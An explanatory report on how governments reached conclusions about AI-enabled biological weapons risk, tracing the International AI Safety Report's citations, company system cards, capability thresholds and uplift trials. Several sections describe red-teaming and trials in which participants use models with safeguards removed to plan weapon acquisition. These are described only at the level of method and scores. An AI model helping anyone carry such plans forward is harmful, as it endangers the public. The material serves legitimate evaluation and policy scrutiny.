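# The evidence behind government conclusions on AI-enabled biological risk

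## What governments have concluded about AI and biological weapons

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism, or a poison made by a living thing, to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons. Since about 2023, governments have also asked whether artificial intelligence makes them easier to obtain, mostly with a view to chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text. Several governments have concluded, in short and hedged published statements, that it may. The evidence behind these conclusions varies a lot, and some of it is secret or comes from the companies that sell the models.

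### What a weapon takes, and where AI might help

An attacker needs the intent to do harm, knowledge of what to make and how, materials and equipment, the laboratory skill to use them, and a way to release the result. Lacking any one of these usually stops an attempt, so help with one raises the danger only to the extent that lacking it was holding the attacker back.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, took questions after his annual speech on 13 October 2026. He said many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He worried that people with fairly low skill might now get further.

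AI most obviously helps with knowledge, since a chatbot can gather scattered information and explain it. The UK government made this point in its 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* and listed the barriers it expected to persist: acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (skill learned by doing that is hard to write down). It added that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed the fall. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security also judged that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

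Most of the argument is about the remaining barrier, laboratory skill. If a chatbot can coach a beginner through work that normally takes years of practice, the tacit-knowledge barrier is lower than officials assumed in 2023, but little has changed if it can only repeat what is in a textbook. Good written answers from a chatbot cannot settle the question, because the difficulty is in carrying out the work by hand.

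Official documents do not always distinguish chatbots from biological design tools, a second kind of AI that works on molecules and genetic sequences. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shape of proteins from about 200,000 known structures. Stanford University and the Arc Institute have since said that generative AI helped them compose complete working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of these became viruses that infect bacteria, not people. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a brief from the US Congress's Congressional Research Service, notes that someone must still synthesise and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has any practical use. On the face of it, then, design tools help people who already have a laboratory, while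 the concern about people without training is that chatbots could help them.

### The vocabulary

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a baseline, usually internet search alone. An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only the baseline. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues used uplift in this sense in a February 2026 research paper quoted by Hindustan Times. They asked whether models let people do better than with "internet-only resources", and wrote that this remained unclear for novices.

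The same uplift can sound large or small depending on which figure is quoted. In a hypothetical study where 5 in 100 people finish a task with the internet and 10 in 100 finish it with a model, the model doubles the success rate, but 90 in 100 people would still fail. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should also quote the other.

In these studies, a novice has little or no laboratory training, and an expert has doctoral-level training in the field. If a model beats experts on a written test, that is evidence of the model's own ability, but only a study that includes novices can directly address whether a novice using that model could do an expert's work.

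Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. Some take place in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material, and others on paper or a computer. Using the results to judge weapons risk therefore requires assuming that people who succeed at the proxy task would also be more likely to succeed at making a weapon.

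AI companies publish their own findings in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Many of the large companies have also set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised extra protection. According to Professional Security's *AI safety report*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the UK government organises, observed that developers often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

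A cannot-rule-out finding means that tests did not show a model to be below a threshold, which is weaker than showing that it is above. A company can reach this finding because the model did alarmingly well, because the tests were too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, or because the company ran out of time to test before release. Precautions may be sensible in all three cases, but only the model's strong performance is evidence of danger.

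### Who is speaking

News reports often fail to distinguish bodies that speak for a government from panels that a government pays or invites to advise it.

The 2023 UK paper and the Homeland Security report are both official government sources. President Biden required the Homeland Security report in an executive order of October 2023. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report, finished it in late April 2024 and released it that June, according to MeriTalk. The Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) is the intelligence agencies' official public evaluation, with information up to 14 March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, is also a government organisation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the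 risks.

The International AI Safety Report presents the conclusions of an expert panel that governments convened, but people often mistake them for the governments' own conclusions. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the 2026 edition, and more than 30 nations supported it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the work. The countries' representatives sat on an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which appears on the UK government's website under the label "Independent report". The writers expressly state that they do not speak for the governments behind them.

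The US National Academies are in a similar position, advising the government from outside it. The Department of Defense and the Army Research Office helped pay for their study under a contract, but the National Academies state in its front matter that the conclusions do not necessarily reflect the funders' views. The Congressional Research Service falls somewhere between the two groups because it works for Congress but does not set out a government position.

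The AI Action Plan that the White House issued in July 2025 is a programme of government action. So is the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced on 24 October 2026. In that announcement the government said that AI was creating new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity", according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. Policy announcements like this show what governments believe and are ready to fund, but they should not count as further findings. The UK is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models raise the concern, are each giving £100 million in credits for using their models.

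### The main documents

The wording for the two remaining entries comes from secondary sources. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the Homeland Security report's warning, and the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) set out the key findings of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A University of Virginia post, also called *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), includes the National Academies' caption on what design tools cannot yet do.

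| Issuing body and date | Central conclusion | Kinds of evidence named | What a reader can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | Violent groups outside any state can use generative AI "to assemble knowledge on physical attacks", biological weapons included | Existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert insights, open sources | The paper; it has no reference list, so none of the four kinds leads to a document |
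| US Department of Homeland Security, June 2024 | AI may create "novel risks to the homeland from malign actors' enhanced ability", in Bloomberg Government's quotation | Contributions from government departments, AI companies, academics and outside testers | The 24-page report |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Design tools are "limited in the capability to accurately model and predict pathogenesis" | Consensus of an expert committee | The full report, free online |
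| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Measures models' "performance relative to PhD-level experts" at writing laboratory protocols | The institute's own tests | Results on "representative subsets" of the full set of tests |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Companies' tests "could not rule out" that new models could "meaningfully help novices" | Published research and companies' tests before release | The report and its references; classified research stays closed |
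| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats"; no passage connects AI to them | The agencies' collective judgement | The public version; policymakers can ask for more "in a classified setting" |
| Congressional Research Service, covering events to September 2026 | AI designs "would need to be physically synthesized and evaluated" | Arguments from researchers and companies, a US standards agency, an Anthropic report | The brief |
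| MI5's director general, 13 October 2026 | AI's effect on bioweapons is "not yet realised", but is the misuse he gives the "greatest weight" | Intelligence judgement | The speech and his answers |

The conclusions quoted here are worded with "can", "could", "may" and "could not rule out", and none states that anyone has used AI to make a biological weapon. McCallum said outright that this had not happened. In the same speech, he reported that his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods, but what he said about biology was a judgement about the future.

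The 2023 UK paper defines its terms of probability: "almost certain" means 95 to 100%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%. Its entry on weapons states that AI can be used to assemble knowledge and could accelerate the fall in barriers, but gives no likelihood for either. The paper's firmest wording on the subject is that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025. People who cite the paper as a government warning about bioweapons tend to leave this out. The paper is also poor evidence in either direction about 2026, because officials were looking about 18 months ahead, at models much weaker than today's.

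The documents also concern different people and tools. The UK paper deals with violent non-state groups, and the International AI Safety Report's finding is about novices. The National Academies committee studied biological design tools and the data used to train them, with a focus on epidemic threats. Its finding about the limits of those tools therefore gives no reassurance about beginners using chatbots. It may also be out of date, since the 16 AI-designed viruses came later. The UK paper, the National Academies and MI5 do not amount to three bodies agreeing, because they addressed different questions.

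The American intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment covers AI and weapons of mass destruction in separate sections. The AI section mentions that AI could aid "weapons and systems design". The section on weapons of mass destruction lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genomic editing among the advances that could lead to new biological threats, but it does not list AI. Most of what the agencies wrote about biology concerns the programmes of states such as Russia, China and North Korea, which already have scientists and would gain least from a chatbot made for beginners. The omission is not evidence that the agencies think AI poses no biological risk, because the assessment mainly covers threats over the next year and they may have kept something for the classified version. But the assessment does not support the claim that AI is putting biological weapons within wider reach.

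As the last column of the table shows, the bodies with the best access to secrets give the public the least to check. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which publishes its references, warned that assessing biological and chemical risk is hard because "much of the relevant research is classified". Governments lack information too. UK officials wrote in 2023 that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into what private companies were achieving. The new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum announced and MI5 houses, is partly an attempt to pool what different agencies know. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported that the centre is to produce "all-source assessments which separate the bluster from the realities". Because such assessments draw on both secret and open material, outsiders may see little more than the conclusions.

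### The evidence that recurs

Five kinds of evidence turn up again and again beneath these conclusions.

- AI companies report on their own models in system cards and similar documents, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report takes its "could not rule out" finding from the companies' tests.
- Government AI institutes test models themselves, usually by comparing a model's answers with those of people who hold doctorates.
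- Researchers run controlled trials, in which some volunteers get a model and others only the internet, and measure the difference on proxy tasks.
- Intelligence services and companies watch what real people try to do, and tell the public a small part of what they see.
- Experts give their judgement in committees, consultations and forecasts, drawing in part on the other four.

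## Tracing an official conclusion to its sources

Outsiders can follow the 2026 International AI Safety Report further back than most of these documents, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attach numbered references to their claims. Tracing a claim takes patience but no training in biology:

1. Pick one claim and copy out the exact sentence, hedges included.
2. Find where the writers attach references to it, and list them.
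3. Open each reference and find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Note who did the measuring, what they measured and on which model.
5. Compare the two wordings and check that the source supports every word.

The executive summary, the list of key developments and the "Key information" box at the start of the biology section are the most quoted parts of the report, but they have no references. The reference numbers are in the body text, which for biological and chemical weapons is about seven pages long.

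### One claim and its five references

According to the PR Newswire press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because of the "could not rule out" finding about novices. In the report's body text, Bengio and colleagues cite five references for this claim, each written by a company about its own model: Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and Google on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The three companies did not all write the same thing.

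Anthropic came closest to the report's wording when it wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it was "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a stricter set of protections Anthropic reserves for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, so the "novice" in the report's sentence may be a science graduate.

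OpenAI's wording was different. In *GPT-5*, the system card for that model, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking "a precautionary approach". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* has the same wording. This is not quite a finding that the risk could not be ruled out, because a company could truthfully write that it lacked definitive evidence of danger even if its model had passed every test comfortably. But OpenAI did switch on extra safeguards, which it would have had little reason to do for a model it was sure was harmless. Bengio and colleagues' conclusion is therefore a fair inference rather than something OpenAI wrote.

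Google reported an "early warning" alert, which is meant to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level. The Decoder's news article *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* blurs this distinction. It describes the model as crossing "a critical threshold" in one sentence and as possibly reaching the early warning threshold in the next.

The International AI Safety Report covers these differences in a box on developers' risk assessments, which discusses the companies one at a time and quotes OpenAI's "definitive evidence" and "precautionary approach" directly. The executive summary and press release omit that detail, so the box is the better source to cite on this point.

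Traced to its sources, the claim is that in 2025 three companies were not confident enough about some of their own models to release them without extra protection. The companies' documents are the right evidence for this because it concerns their own decisions, but they are weaker evidence for how dangerous the models were.

### Counting the asterisks

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated references", which helps show who did the measuring. A reference gets one if a for-profit AI company published it, or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. In a shorter update four months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, used a slightly different rule. They marked anything that an AI company had published, plus any preprint (a paper posted without waiting for peer review) with at least half of its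 authors from for-profit AI companies. A preprint with exactly half its authors from industry could therefore have an asterisk in October but not in February, so counts from the two documents are not strictly comparable.

The table applies the February rule to six claims in the section on biological and chemical risks.

| Claim | References | With an asterisk | Publishers of the marked references |
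|---|---|---|---|
| Companies could not rule out that new models would help novices | 5 | 5 | Anthropic 2, OpenAI 2, Google 1 |
| Models can give instructions and help with laboratory errors | 7 | 5 | OpenAI 3, Anthropic 1, Google 1 |
| Models approach or exceed experts on a range of tests (a chart) | 4 | 4 | OpenAI 2, Anthropic 1, Google 1 |
| AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone | 3 | 2 | Anthropic 1, OpenAI 1 |
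| Earlier trials found little or no effect | 2 | 1 | OpenAI 1 |
| Practical barriers still hold novices back | 3 | 0 | None |
| Whole section, counting each reference once | 81 | 18 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google: at least 14 |

Most of the section's evidence on what chatbots can do comes from the companies that sell them. Only 22% of the section's references have an asterisk, which marks industry sources, but the share is that low partly because many of the unmarked references concern other matters, such as disease surveillance, antiviral drugs and the screening of DNA orders.

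Two of the three references for the remaining barriers, a book and a journal article, date from 2014. They can explain why expertise has been an obstacle to making weapons, but not how far a chatbot released in 2025 removes it. The third is a 2025 conference paper by Peppin and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The evidence of danger is therefore recent and mostly from industry, while much of the evidence that barriers remain is independent but out of date.

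An asterisk is a reason to read the source closely, but it does not show which way the source leans. OpenAI published one of the two earlier trials that found little or no effect. Companies can also test their models before release and with the safeguards removed. Outsiders need a company's cooperation to do this, unless the model is free to download. Discarding every marked reference would remove self-interested evidence, but also much of the best-informed evidence.

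The section cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 eight times and no other source more than four times. The card is the source for the "could not rule out" claim, the box on safeguards, the claim about instructions, a claim that AI is faster than internet searches, the main trial, the chart, the comparison with the internet and a remark that chemical risks have had less testing. There may have been little else to cite. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025), a tally by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covers seven AI companies and credits only Anthropic with an uplift trial. It omits the 2024 OpenAI trial that Bengio and colleagues cite, presumably because of the trial's age.

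Anthropic has issued versions of the card with different page numbers. The trial begins on page 92 in one and page 93 in another, but it is section 7.2.4.1 in both.

### What the asterisks leave out

The section has two references to the Frontier Model Forum, and neither has an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues call the Forum "an AI industry consortium", but it is a non-profit, so a rule about for-profit companies does not cover it.

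In this case the omission does little harm. The writers cite the Forum once on information hazards and once to report that it helped fund a trial of how much AI helps novices. Neither citation is for a measurement, and the trial's results were not out when they wrote. If university researchers publish those results, the paper will have no asterisk despite the industry funding, because the rule covers who published and wrote a study but not who funded it.

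A paper would also go unmarked if a company's only involvement was supplying the model. Academics who test a version without safeguards usually need the company to provide it, and the company can set conditions.

Some asterisks may be missing by mistake. The papers on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two biological tools from Google DeepMind, have none, although the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is an author of both. AlphaProteo, a third DeepMind tool in the same section, has one. The rule may require asterisks for the other two, depending on how many of their authors worked for the company, which a reader can check on the first page of each paper.

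A document marked with an asterisk can also contain outsiders' work. In the trial in the Claude Opus 4 card, the consultancy Deloitte graded the results, and the participants came through the firms SepalAI and Mercor. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, devised several of the other tests. The asterisk marks all of this as Anthropic's evidence, which is broadly right because Anthropic set the thresholds and chose what to publish, but it doesn't show what the outside organisations contributed.

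The asterisks also do not show which companies reviewed the draft. The list of industry reviewers includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Deloitte, so Anthropic had a chance to comment on a section that cites its card eight times. The writers disclose this and state that they had full discretion over the content.

The report also cites work by its own writers, on both sides of the argument. Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who belong to the report's writing group, co-wrote the Peppin paper on remaining barriers. Richard Moulange, another member, co-wrote a study that the report cites for the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and does not discredit the findings, but it means that the report and the papers it cites are not fully independent.

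Company data also appears in documents that would not get an asterisk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a chart of how models score on biology tests. The chart's caption lists the same Claude Opus 4 card among its data sources. The International AI Safety Report and Epoch's chart therefore both rely partly on Anthropic's data, so the chart is not a fully independent check on the report.

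### Checking the wording

The trial in the Claude Opus 4 card is a good example for the last step, comparing the two wordings. Bengio and colleagues call it a "real-world uplift study" in which AI systems gave "substantial assistance" compared with the internet alone.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. Nobody had to obtain materials or work in a laboratory, so the trial tested knowledge and planning but not the hands-on skill central to the argument about novices.

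Anthropic was more careful about this than the report. In the card it calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios".

The label can be defended, because elsewhere in the section "real-world" refers to studies that compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, as opposed to studies that only put questions to the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, similarly distinguishes quizzing a model from running evaluations with "real people", but it describes what its participants planned as "hypothetical". Most readers who see "real-world" next to "bioweapon" will imagine a laboratory. The phrase "a controlled trial in which people wrote plans" would not have misled them.

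Anthropic measured the "substantial" improvement with Claude Opus 4 at 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times the company had judged acceptable. Every participant also made at least one critical error.

The writers cite the same card for their statement that AI lets novices find and make sense of relevant information "faster than they could with internet searches alone". Anthropic's account of the trial supports the claim that people with the model wrote better plans, but it does not support "faster", because it gives the same time limit for both groups and reports the quality of their plans, not how quickly they finished. "Novices" is also imprecise, because Anthropic's account uses the word for the participants without giving their qualifications.

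The chart shows each score as a percentage of what experts achieved, so 100% means level with the experts, who may themselves have done badly. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, the experts averaged 22.1%, so a model that also scored 22.1% would be at 100% on a scale like this one. Each line also follows the best score so far, so it would not fall even if a newer model did much worse. Newer models can score lower than older ones. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18, though one question is a trivial difference and Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand.

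Comparing editions of a report can be as useful as comparing it with its sources. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and that this "could include" instructions and help with laboratory errors. They cited five references, all marked with asterisks. By February, they wrote that AI systems "can provide" relevant information and that this "includes" such help, citing seven references, five of them marked with asterisks.

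The firmer verbs are partly justified because the February sentence makes a smaller claim, about providing information rather than helping someone develop a weapon. But the October edition also warned that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and the February section on biology does not repeat this warning. Both editions relied on the Claude Opus 4 card, which in February was still a company's account of its own unreplicated trial.

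### The gaps the writers state themselves

A reader can find these problems only because Bengio and colleagues published their references and marked many of those from industry. They also describe the weaknesses of the evidence at some length. The main gap, they write, is in working out how much risk a model's capabilities add. Comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare and expensive, and the law and research ethics limit what researchers may do.

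They name several narrower problems. Companies report their tests in varying detail and withhold some results because they are sensitive. Anthropic, for example, writes that it keeps some thresholds and results private and shares the full assessment only with its outside testing partners, so a reader cannot trace those results beyond the card. Evaluators also tend to test one tool at a time, while a real attempt might combine several. For these reasons, the writers consider it unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

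They add that chemical weapons have had less attention than biological ones, citing cards from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Anthropic card supports this, as the company writes that it runs no specific chemical tests of its own and relies on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. The document that the section cites most has almost nothing on chemistry, but readers could easily assume that the evidence covers both kinds of weapon equally because the section discusses them under one heading.

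The writers also report that earlier uplift trials, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found no effect or small ones that were generally not statistically significant. They discount these trials because the samples were small, the participants may have been unrepresentative and the models are out of date. The criticism of the outdated models is fair, but the one about sample size applies equally to Anthropic's trial, which had groups of 8 to 10. The writers do not raise it when they describe that trial, although they state a page or two later that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results.

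They also leave open whether AI mainly makes people with expertise more efficient or enables beginners, calling this a continuing debate. The official warnings about beginners rest on the assumption that AI helps them a good deal.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and the models in its references are from 2025 or earlier. A sixth step for later readers is to look for newer evidence on the same claim. The obvious place to start is the novice trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund.

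## Judging what AI companies report about their own models

To weigh the company documents behind the "could not rule out" sentence, a reader needs to know how a company gets from a set of tests to a conclusion. That process involves measurement and a good deal of judgement, and companies do not always clearly distinguish the two.

### From threat model to safeguards

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework, all of which are published. The wording differs, but the companies judge their models in much the same way.

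AI companies begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse a model, what they would be trying to do and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, much like the ASL-3 wording from 2025, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor there, so it asks whether a model could do those experts' work.

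The threat model determines which tests are worth running. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The company in the example assumes that laboratory technique is the group's main obstacle, so it tests whether its model gives doctoral-level advice on technique. If the main obstacle were getting materials, the same test would be nearly irrelevant.

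Companies can then test the model with questions. These tests are easy to repeat and good for ruling out concern about weak models, because a model that fails an easy exam on laboratory problems is unlikely to coach someone well in the laboratory. A high score is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's main criticism of company biorisk tests, in the essay whose chart drew on Anthropic's card, was that most of the published question sets are too far from practical work to show that a beginner could make a weapon, and that strong models soon score so well that the results stop being informative. Epoch AI thought better of SecureBio's virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems.

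In red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get useful help from the model with a dangerous project, and then rate what they got. They can follow up a half-good answer, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. But as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, red teaming can prove that a model can give a dangerous answer without showing that it helps people in general. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An uplift trial tests whether the model helps people in general, but it is slow and expensive. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests for both threat models.

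The company then checks the evidence against its capability threshold, but thresholds are hard to compare across companies. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the companies' thresholds for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the extra harm it would expect, and OpenAI by what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. They also note that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

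The decision on safeguards comes last. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one example, the June 2026 release of one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved users with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic said it had set the filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

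### The logic of "cannot rule out"

A test can be much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems, since picking the right answer from a list is easier than helping someone in the lab. A score above 60% doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, but it leaves the possibility open, so the company has to test further.

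As models improve, they pass one easy test after another, so a company loses its grounds for calling a model safe well before it has grounds for calling it dangerous. When a company reports that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the model is somewhere between those two points.

It can still be right to add safeguards at that point, because wrongly leaving them out could do far more harm than wrongly adding them. If a company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its model would give beginners serious help towards a weapon, that is enough to justify filters. Filters on a harmless model would block some biologists' questions for no reason, but leaving them off a dangerous one could lead to large numbers of deaths. Citing the filters as proof that the model is dangerous, however, treats a 10% chance as a certainty.

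Poor tests can also produce a finding that a risk cannot be ruled out, so it helps to know which result would have let the company clear the model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the result of its planning trial, 2.53 times, was below the company's own threshold of 2.8. That caution was defensible given how close the result was, but it means the trial alone did not determine the decision.

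Anthropic has since moved further from pass-or-fail thresholds. *Section 2*, another part of the unofficial summary, describes how the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This change probably reflects how companies were already making decisions, but it also gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria to check those decisions against.

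### Anthropic's trials with people

The table lists the main uplift trials that Anthropic has published.

| Model | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan how to acquire a weapon | 1.70 times the internet group |
| Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | The same | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | Experts | Virology protocol | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Experts | Virology protocol | 1.97 times |
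| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 doctoral-level biologists in all | Written biology protocols | 0.64 against 0.37 |

Anthropic reports the multiples without margins of error, which would be wide for groups this small. If the internet group averaged 25 points out of 100, replacing one person who scored 20 in a nine-person Claude group with a more able recruit who scored 90 would raise that group's average by nearly 8 points and the multiple by about 0.3. That would have been enough to move Claude Opus 4 from 2.53 past 2.8.

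The expert trials have the same problem, and the margin was narrower. Anthropic's threshold was 2 times, and its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a result of 1.97. No trial of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or reliably distinguish it from the earlier model's 1.82, so the sensible reading is that Opus 4.5 was at the threshold.

Another drawback of multiples is that the better the control group does, the harder it is for any model to reach them. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists with the model scored 0.64 and those without it scored 0.37, a ratio of 1.73. That is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview is the later and more capable model. The reason may be that the people without a model did fairly well. With a control score of 0.37, the group with the model would need 0.74 to reach 2 times, and it could never reach 2.8 times, because that would take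 a score of 1.04 out of 1.

The difference between 0.64 and 0.37 was statistically significant, which makes this stronger evidence than the earlier trials. But the participants already had doctorates, and even their best plans were not fully workable. The result therefore supports only the claim that AI helps trained people write better protocols.

It is also tempting to read "2 times" as "twice as likely to succeed with a weapon". Anterola and colleagues set out why this does not follow. They write expected harm as

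$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm done by a success. $P$ is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage. Take four stages with a 1 in 10 chance each, so that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI doubles the chance at the planning stage alone, 2 in 10,000 succeed. If it doubles the chance at all four, 16 in 10,000 do. A trial of planning cannot distinguish these cases, and it has nothing to say about $N$. When Anterola and colleagues tried to fill in the formula for biology, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

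Gupta and colleagues, most of whom were Amazon staff at the time, tested a model before release and argue that a company should set its criteria before such a study starts. For the biology part, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned an attack without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Another had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which group each came from.

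Some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the team confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. This does not contradict Anthropic, because the models were different. The study also shows that a company can test its own model in a way that makes the result harder to skew.

### The 2026 verdicts

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities but had judged each of them to be below the CB-2 threshold, with varying confidence. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". It also judged Claude Opus 5 to be below the threshold in July and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1 in September.

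The qualifier "well-resourced" is important but easily dropped. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that Anthropic's tests had found the model could give "a would-be bioweapon maker" significant uplift. Most readers would picture a lone amateur, but the June card described people with money and backing.

The latest verdict, on Mythos 5.2 in November, draws on an exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders have never given a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other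 said they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model.

These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, not comparisons with people who worked without it. Participants may misjudge what they could have done alone, and graders have to guess. The low feasibility scores are somewhat more persuasive because the graders had the work in front of them. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

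thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. His objection is that the numbers go up with each model and nobody outside knows which number would trigger the threshold. Anthropic also revised the threshold itself during the year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on the updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the June verdict with the November one should check whether Anthropic was using the same line.

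Outside reviewers reached a similar position on Mythos 5.1 in *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They agree that the model probably does not meet the CB-2 threshold but think the evidence is thin. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the red teaming, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspect that Anthropic under-tested the model on an automated design task. The model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), worth about $50 at the public price of the equivalent model. The human participants had two to three hours, and the reviewers estimate that their time was worth 2 to 10 times as much as the tokens. If a model would do better with a larger budget, a test with a small budget understates what a determined user could get out of it.

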